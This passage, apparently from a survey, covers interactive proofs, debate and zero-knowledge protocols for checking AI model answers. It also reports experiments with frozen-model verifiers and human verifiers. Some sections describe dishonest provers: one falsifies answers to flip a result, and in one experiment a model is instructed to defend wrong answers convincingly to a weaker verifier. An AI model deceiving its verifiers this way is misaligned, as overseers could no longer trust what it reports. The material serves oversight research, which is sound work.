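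The difference may come from what the judge can see. In many of those studies, only the debaters could read the text containing the answer, so an opponent could help by quoting a passage that the consultant would have left out. In the code task, the verifier can see the whole program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that earlier work found smaller gains from debate on mathematics, coding and logic. It compares debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone, on code and visual puzzles where the judge sees everything, and its title indicates that debate helps. So the 2024 result doesn't settle which protocol is better for code.

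The Merlin–Arthur protocol has developed separately. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a network first turns the input into a list of concepts. The helpful and hostile provers then each select a few to show the verifier. The verifier trains in alternation with both provers and can reject, so a misleading selection should not make it confidently wrong. This comes closer to training against a worst case, although the hostile prover is still limited by its own training.

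There is still no theory of what such players can learn. The table's complexity classes assume provers with unlimited computing power and don't depend on how much data the players have. Hammond and Adam-Day identified this gap as future work, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that it should be the central question.

### Proofs that give nothing else away

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from the conversation except that the claim is true. A developer might want this property so that users can check a model's answers without collecting enough material to copy the model. The property would also help if the prover has access to private data or to knowledge that would be dangerous to reveal.

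The usual test for zero knowledge is whether a simulator, a program no more powerful than the verifier, can produce realistic transcripts without talking to the prover. If it can, the real transcripts contain nothing that the verifier couldn't have produced itself. Hammond and Adam-Day turn this test into a game with two extra players. A dishonest verifier questions the prover to obtain transcripts that are hard to imitate, and the simulator tries to imitate them, knowing only the input and the correct verdict. The prover's loss now includes the difference between the real and imitated transcripts. The prover must still put validity first, because otherwise it could avoid revealing anything by always sending the same message, which would prove nothing. If a zero-knowledge proof system exists for the problem, the game's equilibria are zero-knowledge proof systems.

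The experiment covered only the graph task. The difference tended to shrink as the prover's loss gave it more weight. But the definition requires that no verifier can learn anything more, and the experiment included only one trained dishonest verifier. A more skilled one might have learned more from the same prover.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims that depend on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. Suppose a company says it has a molecule that passes every test but wants to keep the structure secret. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest company. The verifier can catch this only by having the molecule tested, which requires knowing its structure. A verifier that reliably rejects false claims of this kind must therefore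 be able to learn the secret, however the models are trained.

The proof assumes that test results are random and independent. Real chemistry has more structure, which might make a protocol possible. The impossibility result holds even if the verifier has much more time than the tests take, and it also applies to debate. Chiesa and colleagues also give a way around it, in which the laboratory digitally signs each result. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds valid signed results for some molecule, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the tests. This works for every claim of this kind under a standard cryptographic assumption, but the verifier has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and keep its signing key secret.

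## Proving long computations with few human judgements

Some tasks depend on thousands of separate judgements. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts long legal contracts. Only an expert can say whether a passage is acceptable, and a misplaced comma can cost millions. Paying experts to read every contract the model writes during training would be far too expensive.

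Complexity theorists model human judgements as an oracle, a source that answers any question in one step but that nobody can write as code. A laboratory or a web search can also serve as the oracle. The prover claims that a particular computation outputs "yes" when the oracle answers the computation's questions. The verifier can question the oracle too, but it should need far fewer questions than the computation does.

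### Proofs that are efficient for both parties

The honest prover behind IP = PSPACE is too slow for practical use. For a computation with S bits of memory, the original prover's running time is exponential in S log S (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*). For only 100 bits, the exponent is about 660, up to a constant factor.

Amit and colleagues suggested doubly efficient proofs as a source of training transcripts. In these proofs, the honest prover's running time is polynomial in the running time of the computation itself. The verifier's running time is ideally near-linear in the input length, or little more than the time it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

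Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built the first such proofs, for circuits. A circuit is a computation arranged in layers of gates, where each gate combines two values from the previous layer, for instance by adding or multiplying them. In their protocol, GKR, the verifier's time is roughly the circuit's depth (its number of layers) plus the length of the input, ignoring logarithmic factors. The verifier therefore saves the most time on computations with few layers and many gates per layer. Chen, Hong and colleagues now cover computations of up to n^(O(log n)) steps, slightly more than polynomial, if they use only polynomial memory.

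### A sum-check over two variables

GKR relies on sum-check, the method behind IP = PSPACE that removes one variable per round. Suppose that a layer contains the values 1, 2, 3 and 7, and the prover claims that they add up to 13. The polynomial

f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 1

encodes the four values as f(0, 0), f(0, 1), f(1, 0) and f(1, 1). Both parties calculate modulo 101, so they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

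1. The prover sends p(x) = 7x + 3, which is supposed to equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 3 + 10 = 13.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since p(5) = 38, the prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 38.
3. The prover sends q(y) = 16y + 11, which is supposed to equal f(5, y). The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 11 + 27 = 38.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4. It calculates q(4) = 75 and f(5, 4) = 60 + 10 + 4 + 1 = 75, and accepts.

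A prover that claims a total of 14 can't send the true polynomial, 7x + 3, because the first check would fail. It might send 8x + 3, which passes that check but agrees with the true polynomial only at x = 0. If the verifier picks x = 5, the prover has to justify 43 when the true value is 38, so it must send another false polynomial in the next round. The prover has at most a 1/101 chance of escaping detection in each round, so its chance over two rounds is at most about 2%. If the verifier picks from 2⁶¹ numbers instead of 101, that chance is less than one in 10¹⁸.

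### From one sum to a whole circuit

Sum-check saves no work for four values, but for a billion values it takes only 30 rounds. The last step is difficult because the verifier must evaluate f at a random point, which normally requires every value in the layer.

GKR avoids this by working through the circuit from the output back to the input. A polynomial encodes each layer's values, and any value of that polynomial can be written as a sum over gates, using the polynomial for the layer before. Sum-check reduces a claim about this sum to claims about two values of the earlier layer's polynomial, because every gate has two inputs. The verifier uses fresh randomness to merge these into one claim, then moves back a layer. At the input layer, the verifier can evaluate the polynomial without the prover's help.

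In the version from *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a circuit with L layers and S gates needs at most 3L · log₂ S rounds of sum-check. For a trillion gates in 1,000 layers, that is about 120,000 short rounds.

### Why an oracle breaks the proof

Sum-check needs a formula for every gate, such as the one for addition, but there is no formula for a judgement like "does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?" Brown-Cohen et al. note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle.

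*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover system works for every oracle computation, because some outputs depend on every answer. Suppose a computation collects 10,000 judgements and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A prover can reverse the output by falsifying one answer. A verifier that checks 100 answers at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and it would have to check 9,900 for a 99% chance.

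### An opponent that finds the faulty step

Doubly efficient debate solves this with a second prover. Prover A carries out the computation and writes down every step. Prover B, which argues for the opposite output, names a step where A went wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. In the odd-or-even example, B names the falsified answer and the verifier asks a person that one question. If people always answer the same question the same way, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The honest prover can win in polynomial time even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

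*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read when there is no oracle. For a circuit of a trillion gates, 43 bits are enough. Forty of these identify the gate that B disputes, and the other three are the values that A gave for that gate and its two inputs. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits in any debate.

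### Replacing the opponent with robustness

*How to Avoid Debate* keeps a single prover and restricts the computation instead. It models the computation as a circuit in which some gates, called oracle gates, send a question to the oracle and output the answer. A circuit with ℓ oracle gates is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most εℓ of the answers change.

For example, suppose a computation asks for 10,000 judgements and outputs "yes" if at least half of the answers are "yes". If 4,000 are, a prover has to falsify 1,000 answers to change the output, so falsifying 5% of them would fail. But if 4,999 are, a single false answer changes the output. The definition of robustness covers every input, so the rule is robust only if such close results never occur.

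The simplest protocol is for questions that don't depend on each other's answers:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question with its answer.
2. The parties carry out an interactive proof of proximity on this list. The verifier in such a proof reads only a few entries, and it has to reject only lists that are far from every list that would produce the output "yes". At the end, it names the entries it wants to read.
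3. The prover sends those entries. The verifier asks the oracle the same questions and rejects if any answer differs.
4. The parties use GKR to prove that the computation really asks these questions. Otherwise, the prover could substitute easier questions and answer them correctly.

If the prover's claim is false, the true list produces "no", and by robustness so does every list that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of entries. Every list that produces "yes" therefore differs from the true list in more than a fraction ε of entries, so the proof of proximity rejects with high probability. The last two steps stop the prover from replacing entries of the true list. For a soundness error of 2^(−σ), the verifier needs on the order of σ/ε questions, regardless of how many the computation uses.

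Later questions often depend on earlier answers, as when a reviewer is asked about a study's methods only after somebody has judged the study relevant. GKR can't confirm such questions, because they depend on the oracle. Chen and colleagues divide the oracle gates into d levels and use one proof of proximity per level, working backwards. Several different lists may be close to the true one, and a prover could choose among them after learning which entries the verifier needs. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum of each level's list, long enough that no two of these nearby lists share a checksum. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to d.

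These protocols save human effort, but the verifier may still need a lot of computation. Its running time includes a term of εℓD, where ℓ is the number of oracle gates and D is the depth of the circuit. With ε = 0.05, a million oracle gates and a depth of 1,000, this term is 50 million, before other factors.

### Two cryptographic versions

Cryptography removes that term if soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computing power. The prover sends a short fingerprint of its list, which prevents it from changing any entry later. It also proves that the fingerprinted list leads to "yes". The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and checks their answers with the oracle.

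For ε = 0.05, the protocol takes 40 questions. If more than 5% of the answers are false, all 40 checks succeed with probability at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The paper's theorem allows a total soundness error of 1/2. Running the protocol 20 times in a row reduces this error to less than one in a million and takes 800 questions.

The last protocol needs no robustness, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes all the questions and another, F, that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, asks the oracle the single question G(u), and checks whether the answer equals F(u). As in sum-check, two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point.

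The protocol would suit a database, which has a standard encoding as a polynomial, but not a human judge, because G(u) is generally an arbitrary element of a finite field rather than a question a person could understand.

The conditions and costs compare as follows:

| Protocol | Condition | Provers covered | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover, independent questions | ε-robust computation | All | Order of σ/ε |
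| One prover, d levels of questions | ε-robust computation | All | Order of σd/ε, up to logarithmic factors |
| One prover with a fingerprint | ε-robust computation | Those with limited computing power | 2/ε per run |
| One prover, polynomial oracle | Oracle of low degree | Those with limited computing power | 1 |
| Debate with consistent judges | One honest prover | Any opponent | A constant |

### What one prover gains and loses

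A proof with a single prover does not depend on an honest opponent, whereas debate fails if both models support the same false claim. Chen and colleagues also doubt that two models will always have equal abilities and the right incentives. In some debates, a dishonest prover can quickly construct an argument whose flaw would take an honest one exponential time to find. Doubly efficient debate avoids this problem only for computations whose steps a person could check one by one.

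The drawback concerns robustness, and the contract example in both papers shows how serious it can be. If all 10,000 passages must be correct, one bad passage makes the contract unacceptable. Forty random checks would have a 0.4% chance of finding that passage, whereas an opponent in a debate could point to it. A single prover is better suited to questions about totals or averages, such as whether most of the passages meet a standard.

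A debater can write its steps in ordinary language, while a single prover has to send checksums and polynomial values. A language model wouldn't have to learn to compute these, since ordinary software could do it from a complete record of the questions and answers, but nobody has shown that this is practical. Chen and colleagues leave experiments to future work, including the question of which realistic tasks are robust.

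### Judges who disagree or make mistakes

The oracle in *How to Avoid Debate* always gives the same answer to the same question, but people are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues argue that a result which changes with a few human answers isn't very meaningful, so robustness is a natural requirement. They suggest achieving it by adding redundancy, such as rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people.

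Majority votes help an honest prover, because it has to predict the judges' answers and the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. Suppose each judge gives the prevailing answer 90% of the time, and the honest prover always predicts that answer. If the verifier asks 40 questions and puts each to one judge, the prover matches all 40 answers only 1.5% of the time. The majority of 11 independent judges differs from the prevailing answer only about 0.03% of the time, so with 11 judges per question the prover succeeds about 99% of the time. This takes 440 judgements instead of 40, and it doesn't help with questions on which people are evenly split.

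But this kind of redundancy doesn't make the contract computation robust. With 11 judges for each of 10,000 passages, there are 110,000 answers, and a prover can reverse the result by falsifying six of them, all about the one bad passage. The circuit tolerates changes to less than 0.006% of the answers, so the 2/ε rule would require over 36,000 questions. That is fewer than 110,000 but more than the 10,000 that asking one judge about each passage would take. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a formal model of how redundancy produces robustness.

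The 2023 debate protocol handles disagreement among human judges by treating each answer as random. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors illustrate it with a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. One step excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Prover A states the probability that a person would see such a flaw in a particular study, say 3/4. If prover B disputes this number, the verifier asks many people and checks whether the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

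Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, which means that changing each answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final output by at most Kδ. The number of human answers grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

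The number of human judgements can be constant and still large, even when K is small. With K = 1, the printed protocol requires A's probability to be accurate to about 1/600, and its formula gives about 20 million samples for a single disputed judgement. This figure is not a practical estimate, because the constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a version checked in Lean uses different ones.

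Mistakes that many judges share are harder to deal with because asking more people doesn't remove them. A robust computation can tolerate them if they affect at most a fraction ε of the answers. If reviewers regularly overlook a flaw that occurs in 10% of studies, a tolerance of 5% is not enough. Debate with an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly is an open problem, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

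### Neural networks and approximate arithmetic

Neural networks cause a different difficulty because they calculate with rounded numbers. In the sum-check example, both parties did exact arithmetic modulo 101. If both round, their results differ slightly even when the prover is honest, so the verifier has to allow small differences, which a dishonest prover can exploit.

The false polynomial 8x + 3 differed from the true one by x. In exact arithmetic, that error disappears only at x = 0. If the verifier instead draws a decimal number between 0 and 1, there is a 1% chance that the error is below 0.01, where a check that tolerates small errors might miss it. Over many rounds, a prover could shrink its error a little each time until the error passes the check.

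Existing proof systems for such computations convert the values to rounded numbers in a finite field and prove that version exactly. According to Das and colleagues, this says nothing directly about the exact output C(x) of the original circuit. Their own protocol has two thresholds, Δ₀ and the larger Δ:

- The verifier always accepts the honest prover if its claimed output is within Δ₀ of C(x).
- If the claimed output is more than Δ away from C(x), the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

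There is no guarantee between the two thresholds. The verifier draws its random numbers from the unit circle in the complex plane to keep errors from shrinking. If two polynomials differ by x, the difference has size 1 everywhere on this circle. Other polynomials can still be small at some points, but Das and colleagues prove that this is rare. They also set the tolerances by starting at the input layer and working backwards, so that a large error in the output very probably remains detectable at every step.

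The main drawback is the precision required. Δ₀ must be smaller than Δ by a number of bits that grows roughly in proportion to the depth. For 100 layers, a billion gates and a soundness error of 1%, the bound is about 55,000 bits, leaving out constant factors and a term for the size of the values. Neural networks usually calculate with 32 bits or fewer, so under this bound the prover would have to repeat the computation far more precisely. This much precision is sufficient but may not be necessary. The circuits also consist only of additions and multiplications, so other common neural network operations, such as taking a maximum, would need approximations.

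If a customer only wants to know whether a company ran the model it advertised, proving the rounded version may be enough, provided the agreed computation includes the rounding rules. If the customer needs the exact mathematical result, it also matters how close the rounded result is to C(x).

### A correct computation and a true answer

Even a perfect proof that a computation ran as specified doesn't prove that its answer is correct. If a company proves that its language model outputs 42 for Bob's algebra question, Bob knows which model produced the answer, but 42 may still be wrong. The GCD verifier, by contrast, checked the answer itself, regardless of how the prover had found it.

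The caffeine review falls between these cases. A successful debate shows that the provers followed the plan and predicted human judgements accurately. The conclusion is reliable only if the plan was good and the judgements were right.

Another objection is that a language model's reasoning may not follow any specified computation. Brown-Cohen et al. reply that the specification can be a plan in ordinary language, with human judgement as the standard for whether each step was done properly. If nobody has a plan, the model can propose one and justify it step by step. The specified computation is then to check every step of the plan and its justification, and then carry out the plan. A debate can cover both the checking and the execution, so the plan's quality is also subject to human judgement, regardless of how the model internally came up with the plan.

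This works only if the model can write an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. The authors concede that very capable systems may reach results for which no such argument of manageable length exists. The single-prover protocols have a similar limit because their verifier needs a description of the computation and lacks only the time to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

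## Questioning a model without further training

People who doubt a chatbot's answer can question it, though they usually have no trained verifier and no formal description of the computation behind the answer. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model question another. Both models were frozen, meaning that nobody trained them for the protocol. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the same researchers made a person the verifier and proved what the questioning could then guarantee.

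### One frozen model questions another

The first protocol is for multiple-choice questions:

1. The prover picks an answer. It supports the answer with a one-sentence statement, three to five separately checkable sub-claims and a short explanation.
2. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the sub-claim that looks weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends that sub-claim and may change its answer. The verifier then decides again.
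4. If the verifier has neither accepted nor rejected after T turns (12 in most experiments), the attempt counts as rejected.

The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues treat a change as a sign of uncertainty, even if the verifier accepts the new answer. If an attempt fails, the prover can start again with a summary of its earlier failures. After K failed attempts, the system takes a majority vote over their final answers. The user can withhold this answer or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. Most experiments allowed only one attempt, so there was no vote.

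The two models keep separate histories. The verifier receives the prover's answer, sub-claims and explanation but not its hidden reasoning, and the prover receives each challenge but not the reasons for the verdict. This makes it harder for the prover to tailor its replies to the verifier. Sedoc and colleagues compare the separation to zero knowledge, which limits what the verifier learns rather than what the prover learns. The separation is more like the secret coin in the graph protocol, although here the verifier has no coin to compare the replies with.

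The paper's sample dialogue shows why that matters. Asked how to design a quick test for a retrovirus, the prover proposes a method that first copies the virus's RNA into DNA. The verifier objects that modern machines can read RNA directly. The prover replies that copying is standard, validated clinical practice, and the verifier accepts. The answer is right, but the verifier could judge the reply only by what it already knew about clinical practice.

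### Precision, coverage and cost

The main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Coverage is the share of questions with a high-confidence answer, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. The gap is the precision minus the accuracy on the remaining questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the results compare with other methods as follows:

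| How Sonnet's answer earns high confidence | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy on the rest | Gap in points | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku accepts it | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 32.0 | About 3 |
| Haiku accepts it, with instructions to challenge by default | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 29.1 | About 6 |
| Sonnet plays both roles in one call and accepts it | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 13.6 | 1 |
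| Eight separate attempts all agree (self-consistency) | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29.0 | 8 |
| Three copies of Sonnet agree after a discussion | 95% | 85.7% | 33.3% | 52.4 | 9 |
| It stays the same under self-criticism (Reflexion) | 93% | 82.6% | 78.6% | 4.0 | Up to 5 |

(The discussion left only nine questions without agreement, so its gap is unreliable.)

Haiku's verdicts clearly help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Self-consistency was more precise, though: 12 of the 142 answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 24 of 152 for standard questioning. With the stricter version of questioning, 13 of 129 accepted answers were wrong, but it cost about as much as self-consistency. The main advantage of questioning is therefore its lower cost.

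The two methods also make partly different mistakes. All eight attempts agreed on 12 wrong answers, and the stricter questioning withheld eight of these. On the 107 questions where both methods gave high confidence, 96.3% of the answers were right.

The appendix gives different figures for what appears to be the same pair of models and the standard protocol, with a precision of 93.5% at a coverage of 54.5%. That coverage means 108 accepted answers instead of 152. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, so some setting may have changed between the runs. The later paper uses the appendix's figures.

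In the same appendix, a version with retries raised coverage to 79.8% but lowered precision to 88.6%. It accepted 39 more right answers and 11 more wrong ones than the single-attempt run. Alice faced the same problem when she kept asking until the verifier accepted.

Precision can be high because the answering model is accurate, even if the verifier isn't useful. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered and the smaller Flash-Lite questioned it, precision was 97.3%, but 78 of the 86 withheld answers were also right. Using GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier, with up to six attempts, raised coverage from 57% to 75% at the same precision but took about 29 calls per question. The top score on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI was 95.45% on 1 September 2026. A verifier that accepted every answer from a model that accurate would have a precision of about 95%.

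With GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, 43% of GPT-5.4's answers were accepted. Of these, 97.6% were right, compared with 62.8% of the rest. All the chemistry answers it accepted were right. Sedoc and colleagues take this as evidence that a weaker model can notice faulty steps without knowing the answer. However, the verifier accepted only about 15 of the 93 chemistry answers, and 15 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 18%.

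### Why the formal guarantees don't carry over

Sedoc and colleagues state that formal soundness and completeness do not transfer to frozen language models. The prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively, and the verifier may miss a flaw or reject a good argument. They also assume that the prover defends the answer it judges best, and warn that a strategic prover could defeat the protocol.

It can fail on harder questions even when the prover is honest. On 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems from many fields, Haiku accepted 31% of Sonnet's answers. Of the accepted answers, 15.2% were correct, compared with 22.3% of the rest. The 95% interval for this gap of −7.1 points just includes zero, so Haiku's acceptance may have been uninformative rather than misleading. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that Haiku challenged answers it partly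 understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the gap was +27.9 points.

They describe such a collapse as a warning signal that requires no answer key, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that calculating the gap requires one. A user with a new question sees only that the verifier accepted.

The later paper also tested dishonest provers. Sonnet received the right answer to each GPQA question and instructions to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to make the defence convincing, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 cases, an increase that could be due to chance.

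Both rates, 6.1% and 9.1%, are lower than the rate at which Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes (7 of 47, or 14.9%). One possible reason is that honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also likely not to know the answer, while the dishonest prover had to defend wrong answers to easy questions too. Neither rate is an upper bound on the soundness error, because the experiment tested only two sets of instructions, not the best possible prover.

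### A person as the verifier

*Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) had already modelled a conversation between a person and a language model as an interactive proof. Its guarantees assumed an idealized "Effective Verifier" and independent rounds. The 2026 theory allows the person to make mistakes.

Its main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer first lists all J requirements, for example that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so a correct check finds a problem in each round with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model's answers are.

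Three numbers describe round m:

- **qₘ** is an upper limit on the probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. For the schedule, it is 1 − 1/J.
- **cₘ** is a lower limit on the probability that the person performs the check correctly, whatever the model has replied.
- **aₘ** is a lower limit on the probability that an honest model replies adequately, which means truthfully and with enough detail for a correct check to pass.

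In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong passes. A false claim therefore passes round m with probability at most

q̄ₘ = 1 − cₘ(1 − qₘ).

The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄ₘ, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen limit on false acceptance, and rejects if this hasn't happened after T rounds. The two theorems are:

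- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the probability of acceptance is at most δ against every prover, including one that adapts its replies.
- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and the model is honest, the probability of acceptance is at least

(a₁c₁) · (a₂c₂) · … · (a_K c_K),

where K is a number of rounds, at most T, that is always enough to reach the threshold if neither party makes a mistake.

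The soundness proof bounds the score's expected value. If the claim is false, each round multiplies the score by 1/q̄ₘ with probability at most q̄ₘ and otherwise sets it to zero, so its expected value never rises above 1. Because the score is never negative and does not grow on average in any round, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The rounds don't have to be independent, but each limit q̄ₘ must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds.

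### How completeness falls with more checks

Suppose a correct check catches a false claim half the time, the model always replies adequately, and the person performs each check correctly with probability 0.9. Then q̄ is 1 − 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. A review that requires a fixed number of passed checks has these guarantees:

| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
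|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% |
| 3 | 17% | 73% |
| 5 | 5% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 35% |

With five rounds, the completeness bound is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the person may reject a true claim up to 41% of the time. Raising the bound above 90% would require each round to succeed with probability about 0.98. Unlike in the graph protocol, extra rounds lower both bounds here, so a review can be too short to meet the soundness target or too long to meet the completeness target. If the minimum length for soundness exceeds the maximum length for completeness, the theorems don't guarantee both targets at any length.

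This happens with the conference schedule. For 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and the same reliability of 0.9, the organizer needs 332 passed checks, whereas checking each requirement once would take only 100. The completeness bound falls below one in 10¹⁵.

Following up on suspicious replies doesn't reduce this number. Under the theory, the organizer can ask whatever she likes in most rounds, provided that each round has a fixed chance of being a random check. If that chance is 20%, the number of passed checks rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict, though they may well expose one in practice.

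Checking a matrix product suits the method better. Suppose a model claims that A · B = C for three given 20 × 20 matrices. The person picks a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which differ at least half the time if C is wrong. In the paper's example, five checks accept a false claim with probability at most 3.3% and a true one with probability at least 91.1%. With the same total effort, multiplying the matrices in full only limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 6.2%, which misses the 5% target.

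However, the example assumes that people perform each short check correctly about 99% of the time and the full multiplication 93.8% of the time. If the full multiplication were half as mentally demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets.

### What would have to be measured in people

The structure of a task can determine q, as it does for the schedule and the matrices, but the reliability limits a and c have to come from evidence about models and people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states that nobody has yet tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably. All its simulations used a language model as the verifier.

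A study would have to measure how often people do a given check correctly, and how this changes with tiredness, expertise and the difficulty of the material. It would also have to include replies that are accurate but deliberately confusing, because c must hold against every prover. The paper proposes comparing three kinds of review that take the same total time: one check of the whole claim, small checks where people get all the evidence at the start, and small checks where they request evidence from the model. Comparing the last two would show whether conversation itself helps.

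The research organization Ought (2020) showed each participant one step of an argument about a movie review, without the other steps. Participants identified some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Of the existing experiments, this one comes closest to measuring c, although participants estimated how likely a step was to be valid instead of following a prescribed procedure.

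In other studies, people judged whole answers, as the contractors in the 2024 legibility experiment did. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students whether answers to competition-level mathematics problems were correct. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

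Hearing one model argue for an assigned answer hasn't helped people either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on science and technology questions went from 51.3% before such a consultation to 48.8% after it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy on claims about COVID-19 went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy rose in both studies when two models argued for opposite answers. The participants had no checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, so these results don't refute the theory, but they suggest that conversation without such checks is a poor substitute for an interactive proof.

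### What an acceptance means

In the experiments with frozen models, acceptance means that the verifier found the argument convincing and the prover kept its answer. The verifier may accept without asking a question. On one set of questions, 93.5% of accepted answers were right (the precision). In the theory for human verifiers, acceptance means that the claim passed enough checks, and δ limits how often any particular false claim would pass.

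Precision falls on harder questions even if the verifier stays equally good, because more of the prover's answers are wrong. In the GPQA run with 93.5% precision, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. Sonnet's first answer was right on 151 of the 198 GPQA questions, but on only 96 of the 513 from Humanity's Last Exam. With the same acceptance rates, Haiku would have accepted about 64 right answers and 62 wrong ones on the harder set, a precision of 51%. It actually accepted 24 right and 134 wrong ones, so it also judged answers less accurately on that set.

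Even on GPQA, the 15% is an average over wrong answers. As with Bob's benchmark score, the same mistakes might pass every time. The researchers ran each question only once, so their data can't rule this out. The high precision therefore applies to typical inputs, and Bob can't rely on it for the one algebra question he is stuck on.

The human protocol would give Bob a per-instance guarantee only if c holds for him in every round and against every reply. A study finding that people perform a check correctly 90% of the time on average would not justify setting c to 0.9, because some people might fail far more often on some checks. A δ calculated from that average would also be a typical-input figure.

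## Benchmarking a verifier

Developers usually test a verifier on a fixed set of answers whose correctness they already know, and report the share it judges correctly. That figure combines false rejections, which are failures of completeness, with false acceptances, which are failures of soundness, even though the two need different tests.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge 200 written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Under strict grading, humans found 42 solutions entirely correct and mistakes in the other 158. The table below compares two of the models with a verifier that accepts everything. The last column applies the same error rates to a hypothetical set in which 90% of the solutions are correct.

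| Verifier | Correct solutions rejected | Faulty solutions accepted | Accuracy on this set | Accuracy if 90% were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 6.3% | 92.0% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 36.5% | 89.9% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 21.0% | 90.0% |

On the second set, GPT-4.1 overtakes GPT-5 although neither model has changed, and the verifier that checks nothing comes first.

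Averaging the two rates with equal weight removes the influence of the mix but still hides which mistake the verifier makes more often. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted 97.6% of correct solutions and rejected only 16.5% of faulty ones. Skywork-PRM-7B, a model trained to score individual steps, accepted 17.6% of correct solutions and rejected 95.9% of faulty ones. Their averages are nearly the same, at 57.0% and 56.8%. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean because it is low when either rate is low, but it too is similar for both models, at 28.2% and 29.8%. Neither summary would help a developer choose between them, because the choice depends on whether it matters more to reject wrong answers or to keep right ones.

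### False acceptance depends on the prover

Suppose a tester writes correct proofs and the verifier accepts 98% of them. A better prover might get more accepted, so the completeness error on inputs of this kind is at most about 2%. If the verifier also accepts 2% of the faulty proofs the tester collects, the soundness error s could be higher than 2%, because s is defined for the best prover, which might get more faulty proofs accepted. Any measured rate of false acceptance is therefore only a lower estimate of s.

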